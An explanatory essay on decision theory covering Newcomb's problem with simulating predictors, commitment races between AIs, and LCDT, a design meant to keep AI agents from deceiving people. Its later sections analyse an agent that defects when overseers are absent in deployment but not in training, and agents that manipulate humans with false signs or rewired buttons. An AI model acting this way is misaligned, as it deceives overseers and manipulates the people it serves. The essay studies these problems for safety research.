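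In the simulation argument, Ann influences either the prediction or the final choice, depending on which instance she is, while in FDT she settles both. With the 75% predictor, one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, the same figures she would have used to plan in advance. She doesn't need to choose between halfing and thirding to calculate them.

This reasoning requires a kind of influence that isn't causal. The predictor ran the procedure before the original Ann entered the room, so nothing she does now can causally affect that run. Causal decision theorists can object that it makes no sense to ask what would have happened if a procedure had given an output that it doesn't give. Isaacs and Levinstein don't try to settle this dispute.

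Isaacs and Levinstein argue that FDT differs from evidential theory. In their example, kidnappers have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture John. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red with probability 90% if they are going to torture him and 10% if they aren't. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is also red. John knows that he decides the same way every time he sees red. If he pays, a red flash is weaker evidence of torture, so an evidential reasoner pays. Causal and functional reasoners keep the dollar because neither John's action nor his procedure affects the coin. The evidential result depends on how John should form self-locating beliefs, which Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge is controversial.

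### Predictors that don't run a copy

The first reader to comment on Aaronson's post objected that a predictor might not need to emulate Ann. Aaronson replied that she could base her choice on anything. She might count the letters in the names of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar she remembers, and take one box if the total is odd. A predictor that could foresee this could foresee anything else about her, and Aaronson counts any such predictor as another instance of her.

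Aaronson's reply works for a predictor that is never wrong about anyone, however they decide. But few people choose by counting letters, and a predictor could have an excellent record while getting those few wrong. The reader who raised the objection later added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether someone knew and accepted it.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that whether to take one box or both depends on how the predictor works. He describes predictors that people could build today, which use statistical patterns in what they learn about a person beforehand. These are far from perfect but accurate enough for an evidential reasoner to take one box. For example, if a predictor relied on age and education and was right 60% of the time, an evidential reasoner would expect $600,000 from one box and $401,000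 from both. Such a predictor makes no copy of Ann, and Neal argues that she should take both boxes.

He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts, which is beyond present technology and may be impossible. If it is possible, and if a mind is whatever performs the right functions, Ann can't know whether she is the simulated person, so causal reasoning favours taking one box. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several to compensate, she may do best to choose at random, as Dorothea does.

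Cooper and colleagues suggest that Ann should perhaps identify with the prediction even when the predictor doesn't simulate her, because it matches her behaviour. Their version without copies would let her do this with a statistical predictor too. But such a predictor might use only a table of ages and exam results, which doesn't contain anyone deciding which boxes to take. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies, but the existence of such beliefs is no evidence that they are true.

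Evidential, causal and functional reasoners all take one box when the predictor runs a copy, so the choice alone isn't enough to tell which theory someone follows. If an equally accurate questionnaire replaced the copy, the evidential reasoner would still take one box, but the causal reasoner would take both. The functional reasoner's choice would depend on whether the questionnaire's forecast depends on what her decision procedure outputs. A forecast based on her age wouldn't, so she would take both boxes.

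### A copy that wants its own money

The simulation argument also assumes that the copy cares about the original's winnings. Readers of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated chooser finds in the box, and why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation as soon as it had its answer. If the simulation ends then, a copy who cares only about its own money gains nothing from either choice. A selfish Ann with a credence of 0.5 in being the copy should therefore consider only what she would win as the original. Two-boxing is better by an expected 0.5 × $1,000, or $500, and the original gets $1,000.

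Aaronson answers by assuming that the chooser wants to maximise the earnings of the person in the real world, whether or not she is that person. This is a substantial assumption to make about a human being, but it is easier to justify for software. Kovarik and colleagues point out that an AI's designer will naturally care only about what happens in the real world and can instruct the AI to do the same.

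Selfishness has no obvious meaning for identical copies. In a forum post, *Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a writer called pallas imagines a person who may press a button marked "sim". Pressing it pays her $10 and creates 1,000 simulated copies of her in what looks like the same situation. Not pressing it pays her $9 and creates no copies. A copy gets $2 for pressing its own button and $1 for not pressing, and its button creates no further copies. The person and her copies each care only about the money they receive themselves.

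Pressing the button pays her a dollar more, whoever she is. But if she is the kind of person who presses it, she is probably one of the 1,000 copies and can expect only about $2.01. If she is the kind who doesn't, she must be the original and will get $9. One reader argued that she should press it anyway if only the original counts as her. The reader's reasoning was that pressing lowers her expected payoff only because it leaves her unsure who she is, and doesn't make the person who pressed the button any worse off. The reader compared this to erasing the evidence for global warming from everyone's mind, which would make a catastrophe seem less likely without reducing the risk.

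Other readers doubted that the puzzle makes sense, and some argued that physically identical agents can't have different goals. The reply was that the agents share a single goal, "I get the money", but "I" refers to a different person for each agent. An instruction to maximise the original's money avoids this problem because it means the same thing to every copy.

### Simulations inside simulations

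In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor runs a copy. Kovarik and colleagues study two players who watch the same simulation of their own game before they choose. Suppose Ann and Ben are AI agents about to play a single prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A device runs copies of them playing the game and shows Ann and Ben the result. Both want to maximise their payoffs in the real game, and so do their copies.

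Showing them one such simulation changes nothing. If the copies have no simulation to watch, a player who sees one knows she is real. Her move can't affect Ben's, so she defects, and Ben defects for the same reason. The copies can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either. The situation is like a prisoner's dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts.

The outcome can change if the copies also have a device, and their copies do too. To stop this going on forever, each device has a small chance, say 1%, of refusing to run a simulation. In outline, the program is:

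```
History(Ann's policy, Ben's policy):
    with probability 1%: earlier = empty list
    otherwise: earlier = History(Ann's policy, Ben's policy)
    each policy reads "earlier" and chooses a move
    return "earlier" with the two moves added at the end
```

The last pair of moves on the list belongs to the real players, and only that pair determines the payoffs. For example, suppose the real players' device runs a simulation, the device inside that simulation runs another, and the third device does not run one. The innermost pair moves first and sees no earlier game, the pair above sees one, and the real players see two. On average, 99 simulations run below the real game.

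An agent can see how many simulations are below her but not how many levels are above. However many she sees, the probability that she is real is 1%, and the probability that she is exactly n levels down is 0.99^n × 0.01. The usual theories of self-locating belief agree on this, except for one version of halfing. Ann doesn't have to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders because no two instances of her in the same run see the same number of simulations.

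This lets the players sustain cooperation with a policy called grim trigger. Each player cooperates if the list is empty or if the other player has cooperated in every game on it, and otherwise defects. Suppose Ann sees a list without defections and considers defecting. If she is real, she gets 5. If she is a copy, every instance of Ben above her will see what she did and defect, so the real Ann can get at most 1. Defecting is worth at most 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.04, while cooperating is worth 3. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium as long as the chance of refusal is at most 50%.

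Game theorists also study this policy in repeated games, and Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two settings are equivalent. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. In an infinitely repeated game where each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, the round after t earlier rounds has a weight of 0.99^t × 0.01 in the average payoff. In the simulated version, this is also the probability that the real players see exactly t simulations. Any pair of policies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both settings.

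The results for repeated games carry over, including for more than two players. If the chance of refusal is small enough, an equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. All the players here watch the same chain of simulations, so they agree on who defected first, whereas in an ε-grounded FairBot match each program runs its own chain.

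Some of these equilibria are unfair. Ann could insist on defecting while Ben cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and threaten to defect in all other cases if he refuses. With a 1% chance of refusal, she would average about 3.2 and he about 2.7. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect players to benefit in practice, because players would have to hand their decision to an agent that the device can simulate, and would probably do so only if they expected to gain.

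Cooperation requires agents at every level to be unsure whether they are real. If everyone knows that the device can run at most three simulations, agents who see three know they are real, so they defect. Agents who see two can work this out and have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies down to the innermost pair.

Ann can cooperate here without being a one-boxer. If she is a copy, her move appears on a list that the real Ben reads, so it causally affects his choice. Two agents who cooperate because they expect to think alike lack this causal link, and whether they should cooperate depends on the same dispute as Newcomb's problem.

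The copies must still be unable to tell that they are copies, which is harder to arrange for some tasks than for others. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors, Alice and Bob, who will each give generously to a charity only if the other does. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount up to $100,000. The programs receive only the list, so if Cecile's computer is secure, they cannot tell which run will move real money. If the programs had to send the donations from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build a convincing replica of each bank's system.

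## An agent that simulates its own predictor

The argument that Ann may be the predictor's copy assumes that she can't simulate the predictor. Suppose Ann is a program with far more computing power than the predictor. Before choosing, she runs its code and learns whether it filled the opaque box. Either way, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so she takes both. The predictor can't run Ann, but it can read her code and work out that she will simulate it, treat its forecast as settled and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and she gets $1,000. If she had lacked the computing power to run the predictor, she might have taken one box and won $1,000,000.

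Gary Drescher proposed this problem, usually called "agent simulates predictor", in April 2010. He built on versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed. Vladimir Slepnev published the problem the following year, along with a formal version, in a forum post called *Example decision theory problem*.

The result was a problem for updateless decision theory, the proposal that would have Alice hide her low card. Slepnev's agent follows a form of the theory that takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But this form sets aside only what the agent observes, such as Alice's card, not what it calculates. Ann's simulation of the predictor is a calculation, so she already takes the forecast as a fact when she compares her options.

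### What each side can prove

In the formal version, Ann and the predictor both search for proofs. Ann first looks for a proof that one of her actions leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. She takes the first action for which she finds such a proof, and takes both boxes if she finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what Ann will do. It fills the opaque box if it proves that she will take one box, and leaves it empty if it proves that she will take both or finds no proof either way.

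Ann reasons from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, and she can search through proofs of any length. The predictor considers only proofs of up to N steps, but it reasons from the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The outcome follows in four steps.

1. The predictor's search is finite, so Peano arithmetic can describe the whole run and prove how it ends. Ann can therefore prove whether the box is full.
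2. If it is full, she can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. That is the first payoff on her list, so she takes both.
3. If it is empty, she can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. She can't prove that taking one box leads to $1,000 or more, because she would then take one box and get nothing, and her axioms would have proved something false. So she takes both again.
4. The predictor can go through the first three steps itself, because it can prove that Ann's axioms are sound. It concludes that she will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque one empty.

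Ann can prove that taking one box would bring her $0, but not that it would bring her $1,000,000. She also can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, because Peano arithmetic is too weak. This gives her a partial defence, since she has no proof that the predictor is reliable in general. But she still proves only the statement that discourages one-boxing, even though "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000" is also true. It is true only because she won't take one box, which makes its premise false.

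If the two sides swap abilities, Ann gets the axioms of set theory and a search limited to N steps, and the predictor gets Peano arithmetic and an unlimited search. Ann can no longer run the predictor to the end, but she can prove that it will predict one-boxing exactly when she takes one box. If the predictor proves that she takes one box, she does, because Peano arithmetic is sound. If she takes one box, the predictor can prove it by writing out her finite search. Ann therefore proves that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes one box.

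| | Ann | Predictor | Opaque box | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann simulates the predictor | Arithmetic, unlimited search | Set theory, up to N steps | Empty | $1,000 |
| Ann trusts the predictor | Set theory, up to N steps | Arithmetic, unlimited search | Full | $1,000,000 |

Ann has the same goal in both rows and earns a thousand times more with less computing power. The choice of N doesn't cause this difference. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, a later forum post based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gets both results without any length limit. It gives the side with stronger axioms an oracle that reports whether a proof exists, and the other side an oracle one level more powerful.

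### The number game

Simulating a rival can also cost an agent money when the two bargain. In one version of a game that Slepnev discussed, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Ben, a human, plays against Ann, who can simulate him perfectly. He can't simulate her, but he knows that she plays a best response to the number she predicts he will write. If he writes h, her best response is 10 − h, so he can choose his own share. He writes 9, and she writes 1 because $1 is better than nothing. He doesn't write 10, because she would then get nothing whatever she wrote and would have no reason to pick 0.

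Two equally capable players would presumably settle on $5 each. Ben gets more because he knows one general fact about Ann and she knows exactly what he will do. As in the commitment game, when a player is known to simulate, the rival effectively moves first. An agent that cared only about money would also have written 1, though someone who saw only Ann's number might conclude that she cares little about money.

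### Is the problem fair?

Some readers of Slepnev's post argued that the problem contradicts itself because it assumes both that the predictor foresees Ann's choice and that the forecast stays the same whatever she chooses. But the problem itself assumes only that the forecast is correct. Ann makes the second assumption in her reasoning, and the dispute is over whether she should.

Another reader objected that the predictor has an unfair advantage because it knows that Ann's axioms are consistent, while she doesn't know that its axioms are. Giving her that knowledge wouldn't help, since two systems that each assert the other's consistency would both be inconsistent. Slepnev replied that people make more progress by exploring what a problem's assumptions imply than by arguing about them. He said it had taken him a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept denying its premises.

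A more serious complaint is that a decision problem should reward agents for what they do, not for how they decide. We would learn nothing about good reasoning by giving a prize for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. One reader therefore argued that the predictor should have access only to Ann's policy, not to the decision theory that produced it.

Writing out the policies shows how far this complaint applies. Ann learns from her simulation whether the opaque box is full, as if she could see inside it, so her policy has to specify what she does if it is full and what she does if it is empty.

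| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Correct forecast | Ann gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Taking one box in both cases is best, unless the predictor would fill the box for the contrary policy in the last row more than 1,000 times in 1,001. An agent with the policy in the first row gets the million however it arrived at that policy, if the predictor recognises it. The problem is fairer than the alphabetical prize in this respect, but the way Ann reasons still matters because the predictor is weak. If she decided on one box through a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, it would find no proof and leave the box empty. LessWrong's list of posts on the problem, *Agent Simulates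 Predictor*, includes one in which Chris Leong asks whether the problem is "fair".

### Choosing a policy before looking

If Ann could commit before she simulated the predictor, she would commit to taking one box. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) describes an agent that commits early in this way. It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet settled and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting rough probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that turns the inductor's later probabilities into an action. It then runs the inductor for the full time available and takes the action the policy gives.

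In Demski's version of the problem, the predictor has less computing time than the agent has in total, but far more than the agent's brief first run takes, so it can repeat that run and find out which policy the agent chose. The agent doesn't know the forecast when it chooses, but it expects the forecast to match its policy, so it picks a policy of taking one box. Later the agent can see exactly what the predictor did, and it still takes one box.

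The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure of one-boxing, the agent can take both boxes just under 5% of the time and average about $1,000,050. If the predictor puts in money in proportion to its confidence, the agent does best by taking one box every time.

Demski calls the method a "dirty trick". The agent must choose its policy late enough to have sensible beliefs but early enough not to know the fact it should ignore, and he offers no principled way to find that moment. In one of his examples, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. Planting them is somewhat bad for the agent, but never existing would be worse. The agent's best policy is to plant them, but only if it chooses that policy before working out that it exists. If its axioms describe the agent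 itself, choosing after even a brief first run may be too late.

The method also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, no matter how short the first run is. The agent occasionally crosses a bridge as an experiment, to learn about its options, and a troll blows up the bridge only during those crossings. But according to a proof sketch that Demski had not checked in detail, the agent eventually uses Löb's theorem to prove that crossing is a bad idea. From then on it crosses only as an experiment, so the troll blows up the bridge whenever it crosses.

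Ann could instead simulate the predictor and disregard the result. A short argument shows her that acting on very long proofs will bring her only $1,000. Slepnev's agent can find this argument but can't use it, because its rules make it act on the best proof it finds and give it no way to stop thinking or set a result aside.

It also matters when the predictor obtained Ann's code. If Ann is a causal reasoner and expects the predictor to copy her tomorrow, she gains by rewriting herself tonight to take one box. If it copied her last week, she sees no benefit in rewriting herself, because nothing she does now affects that copy. A blackmailer could exploit this. Suppose he has her original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless she pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that she will pay. He won't release it against a program that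 would rewrite itself to refuse, given the chance, because he can foresee the refusal from the original code. Ann gets the same chance but doesn't rewrite herself, so he releases the virus and she pays.

### Refusing to give in

In the number game, Ann could adopt a policy of writing 5 whenever Ben writes more than 5. If he writes 9, both get nothing, so he writes 5 if he knows her policy. She can still simulate him, but he no longer gains from it.

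She doesn't have to refuse every time. If she gives in to a 9 half the time, Ben expects $4.50 from writing 9, which is still less than the $5 he could have had. In general, her probability of giving in to a demand of h has to be below 5/h. When Ben writes 6, she can give in 80% of the time, so she loses little if he sincerely thinks 6 is fair.

Refusing works against a player who writes 9 because he expects Ann to give in, but against a rock with a 9 painted on it, refusing only costs her a dollar. Ben isn't like the rock, because he chose 9 by reasoning about how Ann would respond. One critic of the number game disagreed, arguing that the weaker player is in effect a rock and that Ann's poor result is therefore unsurprising.

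Ann may not be able to tell the two apart. Suppose a share r of her opponents write 9 whatever she does, and the rest write 9 if she is the kind of agent that gives in and 5 if she isn't. She earns $1 a game by giving in and an average of 5(1 − r) dollars by refusing, so refusing is better if r is below 80%. But she has to choose her policy before she knows r.

### Racing to commit

If looking at a rival only makes an agent give in, it should commit before it looks, and so should the rival. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this race to commit could lead capable agents into disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such agents threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any threat they believe. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first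 to swerve loses, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins.

Whether an agent moves "first" depends on how much it has learned about its rival when it commits, not on clock time. An agent will give in to any commitment it already knows about, so one that simulates its rival and finds a commitment has moved second, even if the rival won't exist for another century.

Suppose Ann and Ben are equally capable players of the number game. Each can commit to 9 without looking, or look first and then play a best response. If both look, assume they split the money evenly.

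| | Ben commits to 9 | Ben looks first |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits to 9 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| Ann looks first | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

If Ben commits with probability c, Ann expects 9(1 − c) dollars from committing and c + 5(1 − c) dollars from looking first. She commits if c is below 80%. In the equilibrium where both use the same policy, each commits 80% of the time, so they both get nothing in 64% of games. Each averages $1.80, but they would each get $5 if both looked first.

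Commitments can conflict even when neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

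The two standards can give very different splits. Suppose the first AI can get 10 if the second takes no more than 5, and loses 2 for each point the second takes above 5, up to a total of 10. The Nash solution gives the first AI 10 and the second 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 6.7, so each AI regards the other's idea of a fair share as bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they have thought enough to foresee this and choose better commitments. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others.

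Kokotajlo also considers the objection that devastating threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI may find commitments easier to make, since it can alter its own code, and easier to prove to others. It may also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to rush into commitments would fall for so many other "act now" arguments that it would be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't rely on it. He describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain the problem is big, though in 2020 he added that he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

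### Learning without giving in

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, argues that an updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, because whatever it learns, it responds as its earlier self would have wanted. In the number game, such an agent can simulate Ben, see the 9 and still write 5. Yudkowsky thinks that knowledge should hurt a rational agent only if another agent specifically punishes it for having learned something, and that the punisher would lose by doing so.

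This answers the simplest version of the race, in which agents commit blindly because looking would make them give in. Martín Soto, who has written about the limits of updatelessness, agrees that updateless agents can learn, but he thinks the difficulty is deciding how to use what they learn. Letting its actions depend on more information helps an agent respond well to more situations, but it also gives others more ways to exploit the agent. The best policy depends on what the agent believed at the start, so no single rule works for every agent.

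In the number game with rocks, for example, an agent that starts out believing that 90% of its opponents are rocks will give in, and one that starts out believing that 10% are will refuse. If each acts only on its starting belief, later evidence about the true share won't change what it does. Two agents with different starting beliefs may also have incompatible policies. Soto therefore expects updateless agents to do worse on average in complicated environments, even though each follows the policy that looked best given its starting belief.

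Other people think highly capable agents will solve the problem easily. They argue that no powerful agent can irrevocably commit to a demand and have its rivals know this before they make their own commitments, because the rivals can decline to simulate it until then. Each agent then has to choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with demands it hasn't seen, and an even split is the natural choice.

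But a player could do better by adding an exception and giving in to any rival who became a rock before learning about the exception. This avoids some disasters, and it can't have encouraged those rivals to become rocks, since they didn't know about it. If many players reason this way, becoming a rock early is advantageous after all, and the race resumes. One defender of the optimistic view came to see this as a possibly fatal flaw.

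Soto also doubts that greater intelligence makes agreement easier. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily but has no better chance against a copy of itself. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. The optimists need the first ability to grow faster than the second, and nobody has yet shown that it would.

A more modest proposal is for the agent to be updateless about observations but take full account of anything it calculates. This agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still takes one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but it takes both when it can simulate the predictor, and it writes 1 when Ben writes 9. A supporter accepts these losses because such situations may be rare. Soto replies that other agents might take the chance to exploit this agent, which would make the situations less rare.

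None of these proposals has won general acceptance. Slepnev listed both the predictor problem and the number game as open problems in decision theory, and about 13 years later a participant in the same discussion said both were still open. By 2019, Demski had come to suspect that the basic idea of updateless decision theory was wrong, not just its details. The debate over commitment races relies almost entirely on constructed examples like these, which can show that a race is possible but not how often capable agents would enter one. Research continues, including an April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk that links to Kokotajlo's post. The agenda is on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

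## An agent built to ignore its influence on the agents it models

The players in a commitment race suffer because each one gives in to whatever it learns about the others. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), describes an agent that uses "lonely causal decision theory" (LCDT). This agent can predict what other agents will do, but when it compares its options, it assumes that nothing it does will change their choices. It therefore has no incentive to threaten or manipulate them.

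The design proposed in the post is meant to rule out deception. The authors expect that people won't be able to detect deception by a very capable AI, and they have no definition of deception precise enough to forbid it directly, so they try to forbid something broader. An agent usually deceives people to change what they do, so an agent that sees no way to change what anyone does has no reason to deceive. The authors call this a form of myopia. A more obvious form would limit how far ahead the AI plans, but nobody knows how to set a limit long enough for the AI to be useful and too short for it to deceive.

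### Cutting the links

Causal decision theory can be applied to a graph whose nodes are events and decisions and whose arrows are causal influences. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a causal agent as calculating its expected utility under an intervention. The agent sets its decision node to each action in turn and follows the arrows forward to see what changes. If no path of arrows leads from its decision to another agent's choice, that choice stays the same, like the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

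LCDT treats every other agent this way, even those that would respond to what it does. It has four steps.

1. The agent starts with an accurate causal graph in which every agent's decision nodes are labelled.
2. It finds every path from its current decision to another decision node, including its own later decisions, and cuts the last arrow in each path.
3. It gives each cut node new probabilities. To do this, it takes a fixed prior over its own current action and averages the other agent's responses over that prior.
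4. It calculates the expected utility of each action in the edited graph and takes the best one.

The agent makes these cuts only when it chooses. It can still learn from experience that its actions influence people.

For example, suppose an agent gains 10 if a driver takes a certain route. It can give up 1 to post a sign that raises the probability that the driver takes the route from 0.2 to 0.9. A causal agent expects 8 if it posts the sign (0.9 × 10 − 1) and 2 if it doesn't. An LCDT agent cuts the arrow from the sign to the driver's choice. If its prior probability of posting the sign is 50%, it expects the driver to take the route with probability 0.55 whether or not it posts the sign.

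| | Posts the sign | Posts nothing | Value of posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| LCDT agent | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1 |

A different prior would change both of the LCDT agent's totals by the same amount, so the net value of posting the sign would still be −1.

The prior can affect the choice when the agent and someone else both influence the same outcome. Suppose the agent can instead resurface the road at a cost of 2. This makes the route worth 15 rather than 10 and raises the driver's probability of taking it from 0.2 to 0.9. The LCDT agent ignores the effect on the driver but counts the extra 5 if the driver comes. If it is sure it won't resurface the road, it values doing so at 0.2 × 5 − 2, or −1. If it is sure it will, the value is 0.9 × 5 − 2, or 2.5. In both cases, the agent does what it expected to do. The authors don't know how to calculate the right prior, though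 they say it makes no difference in their own test problems. One reader suggested that designers could adjust the prior to trade usefulness against the risk of manipulation.

### Where the two theories differ

The post compares LCDT with causal decision theory on a set of small diagrams. In the simplest, the agent earns 1 for making the same choice as a human, who picks a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. The agent chooses b under either theory. The human's choice doesn't depend on the agent's, so there is no causal link from the agent's decision to the human's for LCDT to cut.

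A repeated version rewards deliberately failing to match the human's choice. The agent earns 1 point for each match in the first n − 1 rounds, where it knows what the human will choose, and 2n points for a match in the last round. In that round, the human copies the agent if it has missed every earlier match, and otherwise chooses at random. With ten rounds, an agent that always tries to match expects 9 points from the first nine rounds and 10 from the last, for a total of 19, while one that deliberately misses the first nine gets 20. A causal agent therefore misses those nine on purpose. An LCDT agent tries to match every time because it believes that its early choices can't affect the human's last one.

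In another problem, the agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment, where nobody is. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the run in both cases. If the agent cooperates, it moves on to the next stage and forgets the last one. With one training stage followed by one deployment stage, an agent that defects with probability p earns p + 4p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 5/8. The post cites 1/3, which fits the usual payoffs for this puzzle but not these. The best policy to choose in advance is therefore to cooperate some of the time in the hope of defecting later for more.

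The LCDT agent removes the link between its action and the overseer from its causal model, so it calculates that its action makes no difference in training. Defecting benefits it in deployment, so it defects in both training and deployment. LCDT's designers want this result because developers would see the defection in training and could correct it. One of the designers describes the goal as an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training.

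An LCDT agent has trouble when it has to work through a person. If the reward is 1 for an answer that a human approves, a causal agent gives the answer the human wants, but an LCDT agent is indifferent because it thinks the human's verdict doesn't depend on its answer. It does give the right answer if a direct comparison replaces the human's verdict. The paper proposing LCDT acknowledges that the agent couldn't even ask someone to open a door.

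Relaxing the rule to recover some of this ability quickly brings deception back. An agent that counts only its influence on the next agent along each path will again miss on purpose in the repeated game. Another option is to cut the links between all other agents, but such an agent couldn't understand how people influence one another.

### Doing what a tree of people would do

An agent that can't ask for a door to be opened needs some other way to be useful. The proposed solution is for it to simulate another decision process and output whatever that process would choose. The main example is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an imagined process in which a person answers a question with help from other people, each of whom can consult more people in the same way. If everyone consults two others and the consulting stops after three rounds, the process involves 15 people.

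The LCDT agent earns 1 if its output matches the tree's answer. Its output affects this payoff without passing through anyone's decision, so the cuts don't remove that effect. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the tree would approve a bridge design, it approves the design.

A causal agent can do this too, but it may tamper with the process it is supposed to imitate. If it can alter its own model of HCH, it gains by making the simulated people give the same answer to everything, since they are then easy to match. The LCDT agent treats the simulated people as agents it can't influence, so it has no incentive to change them. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an earlier post, describes a similar incentive for an AI that imitates a real person, and notes that an AI that cares only about the present step would never give someone a simple plan just to make that person easier to imitate.

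In November 2021, evhub (2021), who co-wrote the LCDT post, took up the idea in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. evhub argues that an agent can take on long-term tasks without any incentive to deceive if its goal is to produce a particular action, such as the one HCH would take, rather than a particular consequence.

### An outer agent with no designs on the driver

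Suppose the LCDT agent's job is to match HCH, and someone asks it whether to post the sign. The simulated people want the driver to take the route and know that drivers read signs. They would gain 6 by posting it, so they say yes, and the agent posts it. If the agent's own payoff had been the 10 from the route, it would have refused, because it would have counted only the 1 it would lose by posting the sign.

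The sign is therefore an attempt to influence the driver, even though the agent has no interest in the driver. If the simulated people stopped valuing the route, the agent would stop posting the sign, although its own goal of matching them hadn't changed. It would also post a sign with false directions if they preferred one. The cuts in the agent's graph apply only to its own choice, so the simulated people can still reason about their influence on anyone.

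One reader asked how such an agent could be called myopic, since imitating people who think about the long term requires thinking about the long term. One author replied that the agent does this only to work out what the simulated people would do next. It doesn't share their goals, and it doesn't choose its outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Its output can be deceptive only if the process it simulates is deceptive, so the design's safety depends on choosing the right process. This author was less convinced than the other that HCH would never deceive anyone.

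The authors still see some benefit even if the simulated process is deceptive. The outer agent has no reason to hide how its simulation works, so researchers should find it easier to inspect, though the author called this lack of motive "a very small comfort". An agent that can simulate several processes could also let researchers compare them without interference, whereas a deceptive agent posing as a simulator might tamper with the comparison.

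A critic replied that an agent can be hard to understand even if it has no reason to hide anything. The agent needs only to run its model of HCH, and that model could be as opaque as any large neural network. The author thought a competitive agent would have to break its model of each person into smaller parts, and that a causal graph would at least show which parts belong to the person. The critic suspected that LCDT itself contributes little to making the model understandable. If the agent's useful behavior comes from the simulation, finding an honest simulation may be no easier than finding an honest agent.

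### What counts as an agent?

LCDT protects only people whose decisions are labeled as an agent's in the model. If the model represents the driver as a mechanism of nerves and muscles, with no part labeled as an agent, LCDT has no arrow to cut. Posting the sign is then worth 6 again, and so is deceiving the driver with a false sign that works equally well. One reader imagined an AI that accepts that it can't influence agents but has found useful inputs to some "deterministic biological neural nets", meaning people.

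The paper acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold without correct labels. It suggests that a large language model may already have a usable concept of an agent, since so much human writing depends on one. It also suggests teaching the AI to label things as people do, because people tend to see agents everywhere and would rarely miss a real one. However, the AI becomes indifferent to its effects on anything it wrongly labels as an agent.

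Even with perfect labels, the agent can change what a person's choice leads to. Suppose the driver is about to turn right. The agent sees no point in persuading the driver to turn left, but it may still swap the roads so that a right turn leads to the route it wants. A reader raised this problem using the example of two rewired buttons. One of the authors replied that the agent wouldn't try to hide the rewiring, because it wouldn't expect that to affect which button anyone pressed. The reader agreed but pointed out that the agent would have no reason to reveal the rewiring. If developers corrected every case they noticed, the cases they missed would remain.

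The same reader asked what an LCDT agent would expect after burning someone's kite. The agent must believe that the fire doesn't change what the person will do, so it could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Another participant imagined the person miming with a rope attached to nothing, and argued that a causal graph will always produce a score for each action, but the score may be meaningless. One author was willing to accept the inconsistency because it affects only the moment of choice, and asked what harm it would do.

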